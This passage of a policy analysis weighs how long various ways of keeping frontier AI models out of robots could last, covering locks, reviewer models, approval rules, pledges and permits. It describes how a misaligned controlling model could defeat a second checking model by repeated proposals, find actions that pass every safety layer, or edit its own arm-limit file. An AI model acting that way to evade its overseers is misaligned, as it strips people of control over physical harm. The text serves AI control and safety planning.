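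Computers have had limits like this for decades. Every file has a record of who may change it, which the operating system checks before allowing a change, but a physical object such as a knife has no such record. Alt's simulator comes close to providing one for liquids, because it labels each liquid with the substance it represents and passes the label on when the robot pours. In a real laboratory, the robot would have to identify each liquid from cameras and written labels, and it could easily lose track of an unmarked beaker.

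Objects also affect each other, so a robot that may use a broom but may not touch the glasses can still knock a glass off the shelf with the broom. Someone must decide what each robot may do in each place, and *ARC* argues that benchmarks such as ASIMOV don't settle this.

The simplest solution is to put forbidden objects out of the robot's reach. Locking the knife drawer works without any image recognition, as does bolting the arm to a bench too far away to reach the stove.

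### Limits for a model nobody trusts

Limits on a robot's actions can reduce accidents, and semantic checks can also stop some misuse, especially when the user's intention is obvious. Keeping frontier models away from actuators was meant to address a different problem, a model whose own judgement people can't trust. The limits differ greatly in how much they help with that problem.

| Limit | What it depends on | Protection if the controlling model is misaligned |
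|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or a constitution | The controlling model's judgement | Little or none |
| Asking the controlling model first, as Grover did | An honest answer from the same model | Little or none |
| A second model that checks each action | The second model's judgement and independence | Partial |
| Force, speed and workspace limits | A controller the model can't change | Good against fast or forceful movements, poor against gentle ones |
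| A lock or a barrier | Hardware | Good, unless a person opens it or the robot is strong enough to break it |

The second model's protection is only partial because a misaligned model can keep trying. In Zhu and colleagues' system, a rejected action goes back to the controlling model, which proposes another. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful proposals, independently each time. The chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

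$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A developer could reduce this risk by stopping the robot after two or three rejections. The Swiss cheese comparison has a similar weakness. Several imperfect layers work well against accidents, which rarely get through every layer, but a capable misaligned model could look for actions that all the layers allow.

Physical limits also help only if the model cannot change them. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) showed that a coding agent in charge of an arm may be able to edit the file that sets the arm's limits. A limit set in a separate controller that accepts no changes from the model would meet this condition.

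Only limits enforced outside the model can serve the same purpose as keeping it away from actuators, and they do so by withholding access to less. If a robot's arm can't reach the stove, no model controlling the arm has access to the stove. In a factory cell, a fence and a fixed workspace may be enough to protect people nearby, and they take away little that the owner needs. A household robot is much harder to confine this way because its owner wants it to cook, use knives and open doors, and it can do serious harm with any of these even when it moves slowly and gently.

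## How long each form of withholding can last

A fence around a factory cell costs its owner almost nothing, so it may stay up as long as the factory does. A rule that keeps a useful model out of a robot is harder to sustain, because companies give up more by following it each time the model improves. No theory predicts how many years such a rule would last, but for each of the five forms of withholding we can ask whether anyone enforces it now, what event would end it, and what evidence we have about when that might happen. For practical purposes, a form of withholding has ended when companies break it openly without consequences, and a single breach isn't enough to show that.

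Developers, robot makers and regulators have already tried to limit some profitable uses of AI and robots, with very different results.

### Language models and the internet

OpenAI gave a language model live internet access in 2021, although keeping an AI offline would have been the first step in confining it in Bostrom's sense. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a system that answered questions by sending searches to Bing and following links. It couldn't fill in forms, so it couldn't edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answers. Its developers judged the risk from a model of that ability to be very low, but wrote that the burden of proof for web access should rise as models became more capable.

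Fifteen months later, on March 23, 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced that ChatGPT, a much more capable product, would be able to browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. Users had asked for this since ChatGPT's release, and outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. The company therefore limited the browser to reading pages and ran the model's code without internet access.

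These limits had a large gap from the first day, because one of the first plugins came from Zapier, a service that connects apps to one another. On March 24, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had disabled internet access for the model's code while allowing the model to execute over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. The read-only browser lasted as a safeguard for less than two years, until January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that filled in web forms and placed orders.

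In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Tegmark (2023) listed what he called past conventional wisdom about powerful AI: don't teach it to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't let outsiders build it into their own programs, and don't start an arms race. He wrote that industry had broken all of these rules. He blamed commercial and geopolitical pressure and concluded that "No player can pause alone", a claim close to the fourth premise of the erosion argument.

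A weakness of this comparison is that no leading developer had promised to keep its models offline, so companies ignored advice rather than breaking an agreement. But total withholding now also exists mainly as advice.

### A pledge not to arm robots

On October 6, 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, published an open letter (reprinted in Business Wire's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, 2022). They pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans "when possible". The Independent notes that the companies did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the letter does not rule out surveillance and reconnaissance beside soldiers or police either.

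The pledge has had some effect. Boston Dynamics abandoned one sale of its four-legged robot Spot to a firm that supplies police departments. According to Semafor, employees had objected to the idea of fastening flash-bang grenades to the robots, and the company said the deal risked undermining the pledge.

Unitree's robots, by contrast, have repeatedly appeared with weapons. Even before the pledge, a machine that looked like its Go1 was shown at a Russian defence fair with a rocket launcher on its back. The company told the South China Morning Post that it did not support military uses, and it blamed resellers because it couldn't trace the robot. In an August 2026 investigation of the company for Reuters, Martina reported that US Marines fixed a rocket launcher to a Go1 in September 2023, 11 months after the pledge. Chinese state television later showed a modified Unitree B1 firing an assault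 rifle. Udinmwen reported in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (August 2026) that an armed version of a newer Unitree model, the AS2-W, had recently appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia.

Unitree says it doesn't sell to the Chinese military, which may be true. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, examined procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence work. One gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its purchase. Unitree could have refused that sale, but universities are a significant part of its business in China. An analyst told Kharon that Chinese rules introduced in 2025 would also prevent the company from disclosing what it knew about military use.

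Firms that never signed have gone further. Semafor reports that the start-up Foundation Future Industries has a $24 million deal with the Pentagon and has begun tests in Ukraine. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* describes the deal as a research agreement, not a production order. It adds that the two humanoids sent to Ukraine performed support tasks, and that no humanoid has fired a weapon in a conflict. Baptista, also for Reuters, found records of Chinese military institutions testing humanoids against battlefield requirements.

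The pledge is still formally in force after four years, but it did not keep signatories' robots unarmed for even a year. A maker's promise covers the maker's own actions and has little influence after the sale. Robot makers that promised to keep frontier models out of their machines would have the same problem unless they also locked the controls.

### Driverless cars

Regulators have managed to slow driverless taxis, a very profitable use of AI. California requires one permit to test a car with nobody at the wheel, another to offer the service to the public, and a third, from a different agency, to charge passengers. The permits specify where and under what conditions the cars may drive, and companies must report collisions within ten days.

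In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Waymo had a better record, kept its permits and expanded.

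Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 in Arizona, which required much less of companies. It got permission to charge for them in San Francisco 34 months later. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive, so we estimate that the permits caused less than three years of delay, perhaps much less. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain described self-driving cars as widely deployed, though navigation systems in general still work within geographical limits and sometimes under human monitoring.

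### When a limit lasts

| | Models kept offline | Armed robots | Driverless taxis in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Every developer | Six signatories, then all their customers | A few companies |
| Would outsiders notice a breach? | Yes | Only if someone published pictures | Yes, on public streets |
| Gain from a breach | Large | Small for some firms, larger for suppliers of armies | Large |
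| Enforcer | None | Each company's management and staff | State agencies that can suspend a permit |
| Result | Commercial access within 15 months of *WebGPT* | Signatories' robots carried weapons within a year | A delay of up to about three years |

A limit should last longest when few parties have to comply, outsiders can see a breach, the commercial gain is small and an enforcer can punish violations. Three cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters, but having an enforcer appears to matter most. Regulators slowed driverless taxis even though the taxis promised large profits. Everyone could see that ChatGPT was online, but visibility didn't keep it offline because no authority had forbidden it.

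California's regulators let companies operate self-driving cars once they met set conditions. The case is good evidence that permits can delay and shape a profitable use, but it doesn't show that they can prevent one, because the regulators never tried to ban the cars permanently.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a warehouse robot uses a frontier model. A humanoid directed by one looks much like a humanoid that isn't, and it works indoors on private property, where passers-by can't film it as they can a taxi blocking a junction.

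### A ninefold rise in three months

The dates also depend on how fast models improve at controlling robots. Playground reported on November 23, 2026, that relative robot capabilities had increased more than ninefold in three months, after increasing only 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months.

The index rates models by how likely they are to outscore one another on the same benchmark, so these figures are odds. GPT-6.2 Astra outscores π0, the leader in October 2024, at odds of about 100 to 1. A model can win such comparisons consistently with a modest lead in each, so ninefold odds don't mean nine times as many completed tasks. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months, a large gain but less than a doubling.

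Three months is also a weak basis for a projection. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points to the top rating in eight days. On the index's scale, this multiplies the odds by

$$10^{281/400} \approx 5.$$

Without those eight days, the ninefold rise would have been about 1.8-fold. Playground fits a curve on which the odds double every five weeks, which would multiply them by about 1,350 in a year. The underlying data look more like one big step. If that step came from developers training their models on robot tasks for the first time, as Playground suggests, later rounds of training may add less, or they may add more because developers would only just have started. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, and then the leader's odds on them rose 21-fold.

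Playground gives two projections for the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots, of which the best language model now completes one in ten. At the pace since September, it would complete about nine in ten within a year, at about $12 and 3 minutes for each completed task. At the average pace of the last two years, it would complete about a quarter. The projected price follows from the success rate. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each completed task costs $c/p$ on average. At present $p$ is 0.1 and a completed task costs $115, so an attempt costs $11.50. With $p$ at 0.9, a completed task would cost

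$$\frac{\$11.50}{0.9} \approx \$12.80.$$

Playground therefore makes the cautious assumption that the price of an attempt will not fall. Even so, $12 pays for almost half an hour of work at $25 an hour, so customers would still reject the model for most short jobs unless tokens also became cheaper.

The company sells evaluations of robot models, and rapid change in the rankings gives developers a reason to buy them. Its own data also show that specialised robot models are still improving at the slower two-year pace.

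### Forecasts that missed

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee. The median answer was about six years, or roughly 2022. In early 2026, robots still folded most garments several times more slowly than people. In January 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but he expected several thousand. Outside estimates for 2025 range from a few hundred to about 800.

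Some forecasts of what robots could do in a laboratory have been too cautious. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, published on December 22, 2025, announced that robots had completed Benjie Holson's household challenges within months. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could achieve. Andon Labs also underestimated what language models could do with joint angles.

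The examples are few, but they suggest that robots may gain skills in the laboratory earlier than experts expect and reach customers later than companies promise. For withholding, this would mean that a model can often operate a type of robot some years before many customers own one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still describes AI's move into physical spaces as early.

Forecasts of about half a million humanoid shipments in 2030 look almost conservative compared with recent growth. If makers ship 50,000 in 2026, shipments need to grow by 78% a year to reach that number, and they nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026. Brooks's forecast about dexterity runs to 2036, so nobody can test it soon.

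### Motors, magnets and factories

Even a perfect robot model needs robots to control. A humanoid requires dozens of motors, gears and sensors, and Martina reports that suppliers of these parts cluster around Unitree's base in Hangzhou. Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids and 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, has shipped about 1,000 of its main robot, at $165,000 or more each. It moved its motor supply from China to South Korea but still has trouble avoiding Chinese magnets. Musk said in April 2025 that China's export controls on magnets were affecting Tesla's Optimus.

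This constraint is probably weakening. Ben Katz, who helped develop a small four-legged robot at MIT, described its actuators in his 2018 master's thesis, and within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies of them online. Capital is also available. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Unitree's shares opened 629% above their offer price in Shanghai on August 19, though they soon lost much of that gain. Batteries may improve more slowly. Rivière and Denain say the best four-legged robots run for at most two hours per charge.

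A shortage of new robots wouldn't stop a frontier model from controlling robots that already exist. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024. Most follow fixed scripts, and many have controllers that accept no outside commands. If even 2% were easy to connect, that would be 94,000 arms, more than twice the number of humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Manufacturing capacity therefore limits how many mobile robots a frontier model could control, but has much less effect on stationary arms.

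### The five forms

The last column of this table gives judgements rather than calculations, and new laws or a serious accident could change any of them.

| Form | In force now? | What would end it | Likely life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Nowhere as a general rule | A large commercial fleet that takes its plans from a frontier model | Such a fleet probably exists by the end of 2028 |
| Motor-command | Nowhere as a general rule, though most products comply | A frontier model fast and cheap enough to move the machine itself | Two to five years for slow work with arms, perhaps ten for balancing |
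| Approval | In some developers' terms, for high-stakes actions | More requests than people can review | A year or two for routine movements once fleets grow, ten years or more for rare and dangerous actions |
| Domain | In developers' terms, official advice and a few political commitments | War, or a clear gain in cost or speed | Decades for nuclear launch, ten years or more for industrial safety systems, already failing for weapons |
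| Top-model | Nowhere | One developer's departure, or a downloadable model that catches up | A year or two by agreement, longer by law |

Total withholding could end sooner than 2028. Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* lists a partnership, announced in January 2026, to bring Google DeepMind's robot models to the humanoid Atlas, whose first industrial jobs will be at a Hyundai car plant in Georgia. If Google's reasoning model directs those robots, a few more orders may be enough to create the first such fleet. The best reason to expect a later date is that robot makers want to keep their data and avoid paying for tokens. If their own models also learn to plan, frontier models could stay out of most robots into the 2030s without any rule requiring it.

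The withholding of motor commands from frontier models is likely to last a long time on legged robots, because legs require responses within 12 milliseconds. GPT-6.2 Astra takes 10.1 seconds per prediction, down from 15 seconds for its predecessor two months earlier. If response times kept falling at that rate, which is a lot to infer from two models, a frontier model would need almost three years to reach 12 milliseconds. Even then, developers would have little reason to replace a pretrained controller that works. The shorter estimate is more plausible for stationary arms, which can tolerate delays and on which experimenters have been breaking the rule since September 2026. This form of withholding could outlast most of the others and still achieve little, because a model can direct a robot well through the controller.

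How long approval withholding can last depends mostly on how often a robot has to ask for approval. If a robot makes 200 grasps an hour and a person needs five seconds to judge each one, one person can cover three robots, and will probably start approving grasps without checking them well before the shift ends. Waymo reduced its cars' requests for confirmation after the requests overwhelmed its staff during a single power cut. But a home assistant may need to unlock the front door only a few times a day, so confirming each time is little trouble for the owner. Liability also gives companies a reason to keep a named person responsible for decisions such as mixing two chemicals.

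Domain withholding best meets the conditions for lasting a long time. Owners of power stations and governments with nuclear weapons have little to gain from a breach, and inspectors already visit power stations. The weaponisation pledge shows that withholding can fail much sooner in a domain where armies want the product and only the sellers enforce it. State-owned Chinese companies are already buying humanoids for power plants, so the industrial estimate could prove too long if those robots move from patrolling to operating switches.

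Top-model withholding has the advantage that few companies need to comply and a developer can see much of what its hosted models do. California's experience with taxis suggests that a licensing agency could hold such a small group to a rule for several years. A voluntary agreement looks much more fragile, given that OpenAI's newest model was moving a robot arm within about a week of its release. The rule would also only delay robots' access to each new ability. If downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by a year, that delay is about a year, however long the rule lasts.

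### What a few years would be worth

Most robots haven't been built yet, so even a short delay could affect how makers build the majority of them. If shipments of humanoids grew by 78% a year from 50,000 in 2026, makers would ship about 1.08 million by the end of 2030, 87% of them in 2028 or later. If governments used a two-year delay to require force limits that a model can't change, or a hardware switch that shuts out remote control, the requirement would apply to nearly all of those later robots. Retrofitting the 139,000 shipped in 2026 and 2027 would be expensive but conceivable.

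Two years would also give insurers an accident record to base prices on, and give developers time to test whether a second model can reliably catch a misaligned one. In Europe, that period would cover most of the time until the new requirements for AI in machinery apply in August 2028.

A delay could make things worse if nobody uses it to prepare. The number of robots would keep growing while the models improved, and connecting a model may take only a software update. If a rule held until the end of 2030 and then collapsed, companies could connect a much stronger model to a million humanoids within weeks, whereas in 2026 they could reach only tens of thousands. Engineers would also have had less chance to learn from small accidents with weaker models. Permits that let a few robots connect early, under supervision and with compulsory accident reports, would reduce this problem. California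 took a similar approach when it allowed a few driverless taxis before it allowed many.
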